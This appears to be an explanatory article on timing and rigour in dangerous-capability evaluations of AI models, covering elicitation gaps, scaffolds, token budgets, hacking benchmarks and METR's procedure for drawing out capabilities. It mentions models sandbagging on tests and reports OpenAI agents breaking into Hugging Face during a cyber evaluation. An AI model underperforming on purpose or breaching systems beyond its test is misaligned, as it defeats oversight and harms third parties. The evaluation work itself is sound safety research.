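# When to test AI models for dangerous capabilities

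## What is tested, and what can change after the test

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as a serious cyberattack. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy for assessing new models, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

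Testers cannot try a model out on a real power grid to see what it would do, so they give it substitute tasks and score the results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. The developer assembles tasks that represent a plausible misuse, tries to get a high score out of its own model, and compares that score with a capability threshold, which is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The verdicts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are typical. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and finds that none of them reaches "High" in AI self-improvement.

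A score below the threshold supports an argument that the model needs no special safeguards, because nobody could use it to do the harm anyway. But the argument has to hold for as long as people use the model, and a lot changes in that time. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that solves 20% of a set of cyberattack tasks at its first test, and the capability threshold is 50%. The margin of 30 percentage points looks large, and it may be enough to allow for those changes.

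### One model from pretraining to years of use

The invented model begins in pretraining. The developer runs a very large amount of text and other data through it, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its response to any input. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments. Testers can examine a checkpoint while the run continues, but the next checkpoint is a different model, and usually a stronger one. Developers use effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, to express how much stronger it is.

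Post-training is all training after pretraining, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers typically alternate between rounds of post-training and testing until the model meets their specification, so the weights are still changing during many of the tests. Some of this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which can lower its score in a careless test without removing the ability. Bengio and colleagues find that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

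Next the developer builds software around the model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that connects several models, such as GPT-5, to a chat window, web access and other applications. For dangerous tasks, the most important part is the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. The invented model can propose an attack program on its own, but with a scaffold it can also run the program, read the error message and try again.

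The developer's staff may now use the system, often before anyone outside does. The weights may be nearly final, but prompts and scaffolds still change freely. The model also begins to act on real computers.

A developer can release the model through an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests to the developer's servers. It may also let customers fine-tune the model on those servers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight".

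A model can keep improving during the years of use that follow. The developer fine-tunes it again, connects it to databases of recent facts and improves the surrounding software. Outsiders find better prompts and write better scaffolds. These are all post-training enhancements, techniques that raise a trained model's performance without repeating its pretraining. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* lists external tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning as examples.

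### Weights, methods and access

Three things can change after the test: the model's weights, the methods used with it, and who has access to it. Further training changes the weights. New prompts, new scaffolds and more computation per task change the methods. Changes in access alter who may fine-tune the model or hold its weights. They do not raise any score by themselves, but they determine who can make the other changes.

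How much of this a developer can freeze depends on whether it is the only one with a copy.

| Source of change | Only the developer holds the weights | Others hold a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer can stop training and keep serving the version it tested | Every holder can fine-tune its own copy |
| Methods | The developer can fix its own scaffold and cap computation per request; customers still invent prompts and build scaffolds | Only skill, money and hardware limit the holder |
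| Access | The developer can narrow it or withdraw the model | Nobody can recall the copies |

A developer can keep a model's weights unchanged if it doesn't release them, and it can also keep access to the model unchanged. But it can't stop the methods from changing, because many of them come from other people's research. A fine-tuning service leaves the developer with partial control over the weights. Customers produce new ones, but these stay on the developer's servers, where the developer can shut them off.

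A developer can also lose control of a model's weights through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief would be in much the same position as someone who had downloaded an open-weight model, but the stolen model would probably be more capable.

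*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates two possible effects of post-training. Post-training may make behaviours the model could already reach more likely, or it may widen the set of behaviours the model can reach. The training technique does not determine which happens. Fine-tuning on sufficiently good demonstrations may give a model a behaviour it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify behaviours it could already reach.

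An attacker has no reason to care whether a model's ability was already within reach on the day of the test or was trained in later, but the difference affects how long a test result stays valid. A diligent tester could have found an ability that was already within reach, but not one that somebody trained in two years later using data that didn't exist at the time of the test.

### A notation for scores

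*S*(*w*, *m*, *b*) is the score of weights *w* under method *m* with budget *b*. The method covers the prompt and the scaffold, and the budget is the computation allowed for each task. The invented model's first result, *S*(*w*₀, *m*₀, *b*₀) = 20%, is for one set of weights used with one method and one budget.

A model may score lower on a smaller testing budget, even with the same weights. This applies particularly to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that more computation at the time of use can often improve them. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, recommends in an example protocol that testers spend at least twice what human labour on the same task would cost.

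Trying to get the most out of a model, by prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning, is elicitation. Testers try a handful of methods and keep the best result:

*T* = the highest *S*(*w*, *m*, *b*) among the combinations the testers tried.

The risk depends on a different maximum. For an actor *a*, say a criminal group, at time *t*:

*R*(*a*, *t*) = the highest *S*(*w*, *m*, *b*) among the combinations that *a* can find and afford at time *t*.

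The elicitation gap is *R*(*a*, *t*) − *T*, where *R* is the score that a stated actor could obtain from the model and *T* is the score that testers obtained. Fine-tuned copies count as the same model because they start from the tested weights. Every source of change enlarges the set of combinations behind *R*, while *T* stays at the score the testers recorded.

Suppose that a customer who can only send requests to the invented model could reach 30%, and that a group with a downloaded copy could reach 55% after some fine-tuning. The test result of 20% is 10 points too low for the customer and 35 points too low for the group, so it is good enough for a decision about the API but not for one about publishing the weights.

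A developer can allow for the gap by keeping a safety margin between the measured score and the capability threshold, to leave room for later gains. In a companion report on post-training enhancements, METR (2024) says these gains can come from the developer's own work before the next round of tests and from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they have stolen the weights.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

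If testers get a model to break into a practice network, they have shown that it can, and later research cannot undo that result. If they fail, they have learned only that they could not get it to do so with their methods and budget. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do but a failure sets no upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have got the most out of a model. The paper cites a case in which, by its account, a new scaffold took the same model from exploiting 5% of a set of software flaws to exploiting 71% on a single attempt.

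Successes also need checking, because the model may have memorised the answer or the task may contain a bug. METR calls for checks on both. Even a real success on a practice task may not carry over to messier conditions outside the test. Careful work can reduce these problems, but it can't establish in the same way that a model that fails a test lacks the capability.

Scores vary between runs, so METR advises a developer who wants to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold to repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval lies below it, or else to treat the model as above it. If the invented model solved 20 of 100 independent tasks, its 95% interval would run from about 13% to 29%, well below 50%. More tasks would narrow the interval, but the interval would still apply only to *S*(*w*₀, *m*₀, *b*₀). A better scaffold is a different *m*, and a thousand more runs with the old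 scaffold would give no information about how the model would score with the better one.

According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revised policy, OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. AI Lab Watch objects that such tests are meant to establish an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a developer who argues that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs an upper bound, which is what the tests are weakest at establishing.

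Barnett and Thiergart concede in principle that this problem has a partial solution. To rule out misuse by people, testers need to reach only *R* for the actors who might plausibly attempt it, not the highest score that any method could ever produce. Testers can exceed that *R* if they are better at elicitation than those actors. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives the example of a red team (a group that plays the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team probably outnumbers all the lone-wolf terrorists who might try to use the model, and each member is likely to be more skilled. Testers inside a company can have further advantages, such as a version of the model without refusal training. If these advantages are large enough, *T* exceeds *R* and the elicitation gap is negative.

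It is unclear how often this works in practice. Barnett and Thiergart think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to draw out models' full capabilities, and they doubt that testers can match a state. Shah and colleagues also warn that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer did. In experiments, models have also scored below their ability on tests, a behaviour known as sandbagging, so even an expert team can underestimate a model.

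The comparison also weakens over time, because those 100 contractors stand in for attackers who use today's methods. Once the weights are public, attackers can use any method the field later invents, and Redwood Research doubts that a developer can find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community. A failure by strong testers can therefore put an upper limit on what weaker actors will achieve, but only while methods and access stay roughly the same.

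### Too early and too late

This makes it hard to decide when to test. An early test misses gains from later training and from methods not yet invented. The hypothetical model might score 20% at a checkpoint and exceed 50% before its release. A later test captures more of these gains, but a model can cause harm before it is released. Thieves can steal weights as soon as they exist, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that training or internal use of a powerful model with harmful aims could itself lead to a loss of control.

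The second worry became less hypothetical in July 2026. According to an investigation that METR published the following month, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites that incident, along with early evidence that the company's forthcoming model Astra might meet its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, as a reason to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. OpenAI's policy already required safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level and during development for one at the Critical level, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

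A single test date is unlikely to suit every decision about a model. According to METR, a developer might want to hold the model's weights, use it internally, deploy it, or build an improved version, for instance with four times the effective compute. Before each step, the developer should adjust the measured score for any gains that could follow from it. For example, a score of 20% might be low enough for internal use but too high for building the improved version.

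The obvious remedy is to test again, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for risk assessment throughout a model's life, including after deployment. A developer who plans to retest needs retest triggers, which are events, amounts of growth or lapses of time that require a new assessment. A developer who would rather test once needs a stabilisation condition, a stated test of whether further change in capability is small enough for the assessment to be relied on. A developer who cannot show that the model is below the threshold or that it will stay there can use precautionary classification, which means treating the model as above the threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies did something close to this in 2025, when they released models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological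 weapons.

Retesting works only while the developer can still act on the result. Redwood Research makes retesting conditional on the software staying secure on the developer's own servers, where the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. If the developer of the invented model releases its weights for download, it can run the same tests a year later and get 55%, but it cannot withdraw the copies. The assessment before an open release therefore has to account for the fine-tuning that other people might do afterwards, as METR advises.

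## How much a finished model's test scores rise later

The safety margin a developer needs depends on how far scores tend to rise after a test. To measure this cleanly, researchers would rerun the same tasks, changing the weights, the method or the budget one at a time. They have rarely done this. Most published comparisons change at least two of the three, and some also change the model or the tasks, so a reader has to separate the effects of these changes in the largest figures to learn how much one finished model improved.

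### Gains converted into training compute

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure these gains. They reviewed published techniques and sorted them into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (generating many answers and selecting one) and data (making better examples for fine-tuning).

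Ten points on a maths test may represent much more progress than ten points on a reading test, so Davidson and colleagues converted every gain into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply the training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores *p* once it has the enhancement, and a plain model of the same family would need compute *C*′ to score *p*. Then

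compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*.

The simplest example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, the version with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) outscored the version with 175 billion when only the smaller model's prompt included a few solved examples. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes. OpenAI trained every size on the same 300 billion tokens, so the larger version used about 175 / 6.7, or 26, times as much compute. Because the smaller model scored higher, adding the examples improved its score by more than a 26-fold increase in training compute did.

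| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on tests of maths, facts and dates; none in translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Putting a few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on SuperGLUE; about 2 on two other tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several courses of action | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times as much |
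| Solution choice | A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths test | About 200 times as much |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | Over 67 on hard maths tests; about 5 on easier ones | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements in the review improved scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

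These figures combine all three sources of change. Putting solved examples in a prompt is a new method, training on cleaned data produces new weights, and picking the best of 100 answers mostly means using more compute.

Davidson and colleagues also ran no experiments. They took scores from the papers that introduced each technique, and researchers have a reason to choose benchmarks that make their own technique look good. The estimates for chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, also depend heavily on which models are used. With Google's PaLM models, the gain was about 9 on several benchmarks. But Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little data for its size, so the larger model was weaker than it should have been and the technique looked better by comparison. With data from another family of models, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets.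 On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation was meaningless.

The ratio also becomes very large when extra training compute barely helps. One extrapolation in the paper puts it at 1.2 million on a maths benchmark, and Davidson and colleagues concede that some of these estimates seem implausibly high. The ratio is not meaningful for tasks that a bare model cannot attempt, such as running a program and reading the result, and many cyberattack tasks are of this kind. The review is good evidence that cheap gains are common, but weak evidence of how large any one of them is.

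### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR measured such gains directly in 2024. It gave agents built on OpenAI's models 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, repairing servers, answering difficult questions and a little hacking. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task. With a simple scaffold, the pretrained version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks (±2), while the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after several rounds of post-training, succeeded on 30% (±6). OpenAI's post-training helped about as much as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

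METR itself then tried to improve on the June version. It changed the prompts, added tools for browsing and editing files, and trained a reward model on 8,947 human ratings to choose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38% (±6), but the increase was not statistically significant.

METR's work may still have had an effect. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the scores are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of about 16 points.

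The study may overstate later gains. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, so OpenAI's post-training may look more effective than it was. METR also chose tasks partly because agents of this strength could solve some of them, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. But the study may also understate later gains, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's own service and left many obvious techniques untried. The tasks were mostly harmless, and METR thought it plausible that dangerous abilities had more room to improve because OpenAI had put less work into them. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically improve a model already competently trained as an agent, although it still expected substantial room for improvement.

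METR's 8-point gain and the fivefold and twentyfold gains can both be right, because they are measured from different starting points. Davidson and colleagues mostly compare an enhanced model with a plain one, and the enhancements they list include the kind of instruction training that helped raise GPT-4 from 5% to 30%. METR made its improvements on top of that training. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several enhancements serve the same task, so they would expect a smaller gain at that stage.

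An improvement can look modest in points but large in compute. In one case studied by Davidson and colleagues, a better way of training a model to check maths solutions raised the score by 8 points, as much as METR's gain. In the same experiment, about 200 times more pretraining compute raised the score by 20 points, so they convert the 8 points into a compute-equivalent gain of 200^(8/20), or about 8. That conversion doesn't carry over to METR's tasks.

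### Two hacking benchmarks, tested again

METR began with a reasonably good agent. Testers of two cyber benchmarks began with much worse methods, and later testers got far higher scores.

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CyberSecEval 2*, gave language models short programs containing a deliberate flaw and asked for an input that would exploit it. The models did badly, and Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models in their present state weren't likely to disrupt cyber attack or defence.

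Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, argued that the test was unrealistically difficult because a model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Their scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, run code, inspect the program as it ran, and have its solutions checked automatically. They first reran the original prompt on the same models, so the comparison does not depend on a change of model. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows, where 1.00 means it solved everything.

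| Test category | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected tasks) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, the new scaffold raised the score by 0.69 on a single attempt, whereas 20 attempts with the old prompt raised it by only 0.18. In the memory corruption tests, extra attempts and the new scaffold each raised the score by 0.32 on their own, and by 0.55 together.

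Glazunov and Brand report in their summary that the memory corruption score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. The 0.76 was GPT-4 Turbo's best score, but many of the original programs had an unintended solution that was much easier to find. After they removed it, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell to 0.55. Its earlier score was also 0.16, not 0.24.

Naptime helped some models much more than others. In the buffer overflow tests with 20 attempts, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 0.19 to only 0.21, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 0.02 to 0.99. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.26, then 0.72 after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt to state the task more clearly. Few developers would consider that change a new technique.

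The other benchmark, InterCode-CTF, has 100 hacking exercises at high-school level that each require the model to find a hidden piece of text called a flag. GPT-4 solved 40 of them when the benchmark's creators tested it in 2023. Google DeepMind later tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 of the exercises, and it solved 24. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) then reached 81 of 85, or 95%, after some weeks of work on prompts, tools and repeated attempts. They concluded that earlier studies had underestimated the models' abilities.

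Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research also used newer models than the earlier studies did. They used GPT-4o for most of the work and o1-preview for planning. They left out 15 tasks, most of which depended on web pages that were no longer available, and allowed five attempts at each of the others. The rise from 29% to 95% therefore doesn't measure how much one model improved.

Their paper contains a better comparison. With the original agent design, GPT-4o solved 30% of the 85 tasks in a single attempt and 50% in ten attempts. With the new design and five attempts, it solved 92% when it also did the planning. That is still a very large gain for one model. Some of it came from the repeated attempts and longer runs, but better prompts and tools probably account for most of it. No single improvement was essential, because the score never fell by more than ten points when Turtayev and colleagues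 removed one at a time and kept the same models.

Some of the answers may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Turtayev and colleagues told their agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, although seven of these came so quickly that the tasks may simply have been easy. They suspect that the training data included part of the benchmark. Memorised answers could explain some of the difference between GPT and Gemini models, but they are a poor explanation for the rise from 30% to 92%, because GPT-4o had the same training data behind it both times. (Extra attempts do give a model more chances to recall an answer.)

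How much a model's score rises later depends heavily on how hard the first testers tried. The original InterCode agent could take only ten actions per task and saw at most 500 characters of each result, and Bhatt and colleagues allowed no reasoning. When the first test is this restrictive, a later tester can gain 60 points or more with fairly ordinary improvements. METR, by contrast, struggled to gain 8 points on a model and scaffold that already worked together reasonably well.

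Neither rerun shows that the models could carry out serious attacks. Glazunov and Brand point out that their exercises always contain a flaw and make clear where the input goes, while much of a real researcher's work is finding the right place to look.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

Scaffolds can still make a large difference to a model's score. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores from the same day for OpenAI's new model on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

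ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, calls these scaffolds harnesses. Its Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work.

A larger budget doesn't explain the difference. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, and the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. That is 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

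The technique was already public. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claimed that retained reasoning and condensed conversations had tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did so. Part of that gain came from the scaffold rather than the new model. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

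ARC-AGI-3 shows that a scaffold alone can raise a current model's score by 37 points, so a developer can't assume that large gains from better methods ended with the crude agents of 2023 and 2024. But the benchmark tests nothing dangerous, and it can't show how far the same scaffold would raise a score for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The Provider Adapter helps a model remember what it has worked out, which is useful in a long game and presumably also in a long intrusion into a network, but much less useful for a question the model can answer in one reply. A harmless benchmark also doesn't show whether a new method would get past a model's refusals. Astra's 99.9% is practically the maximum, so the benchmark can no longer measure any further improvement in that model.

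### Further training

The ARC scores rose without any change to the weights. Further training, which does change them, can produce gains of a similar size. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rewarding it mainly for correct answers. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's score on a single attempt rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

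DeepSeek started from one pretrained model, so none of the gain came from a larger or better pretraining run. Part of it came from using more computation per answer, because the model learned to write much longer chains of reasoning before answering. A pretrained model is also easy to improve on, as METR's 5% score with pretrained GPT-4 suggests. DeepSeek's result is therefore most relevant to tests of a pretrained checkpoint. It is a weaker guide to how much outsiders could improve a finished product that has already had this kind of training.

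*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) describes a smaller example, in which Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 486 recordings of successful attempts at hacking exercises. The agents gained up to 11.6 percentage points. Many people who could never afford to pretrain a model could obtain a few hundred such recordings. But a recording counted as successful if it ended in the right flag, however the agent had found it, so the agents may have learned some shortcuts that work only in exercises.

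### Larger budgets

A tester can also keep the same weights and scaffold and let the model work for longer. This had limited value in 2024, when METR found that its agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task.

Newer models can make use of far larger token budgets than older ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular each gave recent models much larger budgets than usual on private sets of hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models from before November 2025 gained less from the extra tokens. AISI could not precisely separate the effect of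 the models from that of the scaffolds, and its samples were too small to determine the true success rates.

AISI later measured the effect using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first. One of AISI's tests is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

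The token budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving. AISI found that, for models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps using the smaller budget will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

Even 50 million tokens may not be enough. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks, the model's performance was still rising at the 100-million-token limit.

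*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that larger budgets also substantially improved scores outside hacking, in mathematics, academic questions and general computer tasks. Letting a model submit several answers helped on most benchmarks, but the value of longer runs, parallel attempts and outside feedback depended on the benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that more computation is most useful where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. If so, small budgets will understate a model's ability more in hacking tests than in written tests of medical or biological advice.

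Evidence also suggests that longer runs bring diminishing returns. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems on four benchmarks with 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four systems improved throughout that range. At first, a longer run gained more than independent attempts using the same number of tokens, but it gained less beyond a point that differed between systems and tasks.

Gains of this kind get expensive for testers much sooner than for attackers. At its limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run. If each doubling continues to add the same number of points, matching the gain from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would take another 20-fold increase, to a billion tokens, at roughly $200 per run. That adds up for a tester who has to run hundreds of tasks several times each, but it is very little for a criminal group with one valuable target. AISI also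 notes that the price of a token falls over time, so attackers will be able to afford more tokens and get higher scores from an old model, even if nobody retrains it or invents a better scaffold.

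## How testers draw out a capability, and when they stop

Later gains depend heavily on how hard the first testers tried, so a developer who wants a result to last needs a standard for how much work is enough. In 2024, METR published example guidelines that give testers a procedure with a stopping point. The final score should represent what the model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement, but testers shouldn't have to make every improvement themselves. Instead, they look at why the model fails and treat any failure that would be easy to fix as already fixed.

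### METR's procedure

Testers need a development set of tasks, which they can study and practise on as much as they like, and a separate test set, which they keep for the final score. If they tuned the model on the test set, the score would partly measure how well they had prepared it for those tasks.

Testers begin with basic fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. They also give it the best scaffold available. The scaffold must at least let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the results, and manage tasks too long to fit into the text it can take in at once. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the strongest.

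The testers then run the model on the development set, read the records of its attempts and sort the failures into three types.

| Type | How testers recognise it | Examples | What happens in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A little training, a better scaffold or a bug fix removes it, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks | The model refuses on ethical grounds; a bug cuts off the instructions | Testers repair it or count the run as a success |
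| Real | It has no obvious fix, and more work may not help | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it can't use information from earlier in the task | It remains a failure |
| Trade-off | It is easy to fix on one task, but the fix may cause problems on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites | Testers either repair it, or work on it beforehand and let any remaining failures stand |

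Testers can struggle to tell a bad habit from a real limitation. METR calls a habit spurious if an attentive person without expert knowledge could spot and correct it, if GPT-4 could learn to identify it accurately, and if the model keeps making the mistake in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are has a habit that testers can probably correct. But if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will need, METR counts that as a real failure.

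After each round of repairs, the testers run the development set again and sort whatever still fails. They can stop when they meet both of these conditions:

1. They have fixed or patched over every spurious failure.
2. They have either addressed every major type of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new types emerge once they have fixed those.

Patching over a failure means correcting it by hand in a particular run and letting the model continue. For real failures, METR asks only for a good-faith effort to address them, so some may remain. Without the "top five" alternative, the work might never end, since each repair lets the model get further into a task and run into new obstacles.

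The testers then run the model on the test set. They can still fix spurious failures there, along with any trade-offs or real failures they decided beforehand to patch over. All other failures count against the model.

### The rule applied to a failure log

Suppose the developer of the invented model has 50 cyberattack tasks in its development set. The model solves 10 of them, the same 20% as in its first test. The testers log the 40 failures, make one round of repairs, and run the set again.

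| Cause of failure | Type | Failed runs before repairs | Failed runs after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | Spurious | 10 | 0 |
| Misunderstands how a program uses memory | Real | 8 | 5 |
| Runs out of tokens because it checks every step | Trade-off | 7 | 2 |
| Doesn't see the end of the instructions because of a bug | Spurious | 6 | 0 |
| Loses track of what it found earlier | Real | 5 | 3 |
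| Submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left | Spurious | 4 | 0 |
| Works on the wrong machine | Real | 0 | 8 |
| Can't read certain web pages | Trade-off | 0 | 6 |
| Waits for a human to confirm its plan | Spurious | 0 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **40** | **28** |

The testers have now addressed the five largest causes, and new types of failure have appeared, so the testers meet the second condition. But they can't stop yet, because waiting for confirmation is a spurious failure. They add a line to the prompt telling the model that nobody will reply. Two of the four runs then succeed, and in the other two the model works on the wrong machine. The model has now solved 24 of the 50 tasks, and the testers may stop.

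Of the 26 remaining failures, 16 have causes the testers never tried to fix (10 runs on the wrong machine and 6 with unreadable web pages). Another team might start with those. The rule limits how much work the testers must do, but it doesn't show that the score has levelled off.

The model solves 38 of the 100 new tasks in the test set. Six of its failures are spurious, and four of those runs succeed after repairs, which raises the score to 42%. METR would also let the testers count all six as successes, for a score of 44%. Both scores are much closer to the capability threshold of 50% than the model's first score of 20%. A score of 42% is higher than the 30% that a customer using the API could reach in the earlier example, but lower than the 55% that a group with a downloaded copy could reach after fine-tuning.

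### Checks for mistakes and for gaming

The invented model scored 48% on the development set and 42% on the test set. With so few tasks, chance could explain the difference. A much larger difference could mean that the testers had overfitted, or tailored the agent to the development tasks, particularly if the agent failed in different ways on the test set. METR suggests also running a less tailored agent to see whether the tailoring lowered the test score.

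Success rates should also fall as tasks get harder. If the model fails even fairly easy tasks, the testers may have elicited its abilities poorly. If it sometimes solves very hard ones, guessing may be enough to succeed. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, can point to ambiguous instructions or software that sometimes crashes.

A developer that wants to avoid safeguards has a reason to prefer a low score. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the score significantly, METR therefore treats that as evidence of gaming. An outside reviewer can read the failed runs and check why each one still counts as a failure. For example, the testers may have tried to fix that type of problem on the development set without success, or may never have seen it there.

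The procedure can also make a model look too capable if testers wrongly treat failures as spurious, as METR's *Autonomy evals guide* warns. In the example, they could have called working on the wrong machine a bad habit and counted all such runs as successes. Successes can be spurious too, but METR makes them harder to dismiss. Testers should alter and rerun a task the model has passed only if there is a clear bug, or if a new trial with people shows that the task has become significantly easier. Before they exclude a task because the model has memorised the answer, they need specific evidence of this, not just a surprisingly high score.

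Finally, the testers write a report and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is sufficient. METR accepts that another team might still try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week. The testers need only declare that no known approach would predictably do so.

That promise is modest, but it would have exposed some of the weak tests of 2024. The team that tested models on CyberSecEval 2 without letting them reason step by step could hardly have signed it, because that was already a well-known way to raise scores. The promise would not have guarded against a method invented the following year. METR recommends checking declarations afterwards by asking another team to try to improve the score significantly.

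### Practice in 2025 and 2026

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or run experiments to test whether the three types of failure are distinct and behave as it expected. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

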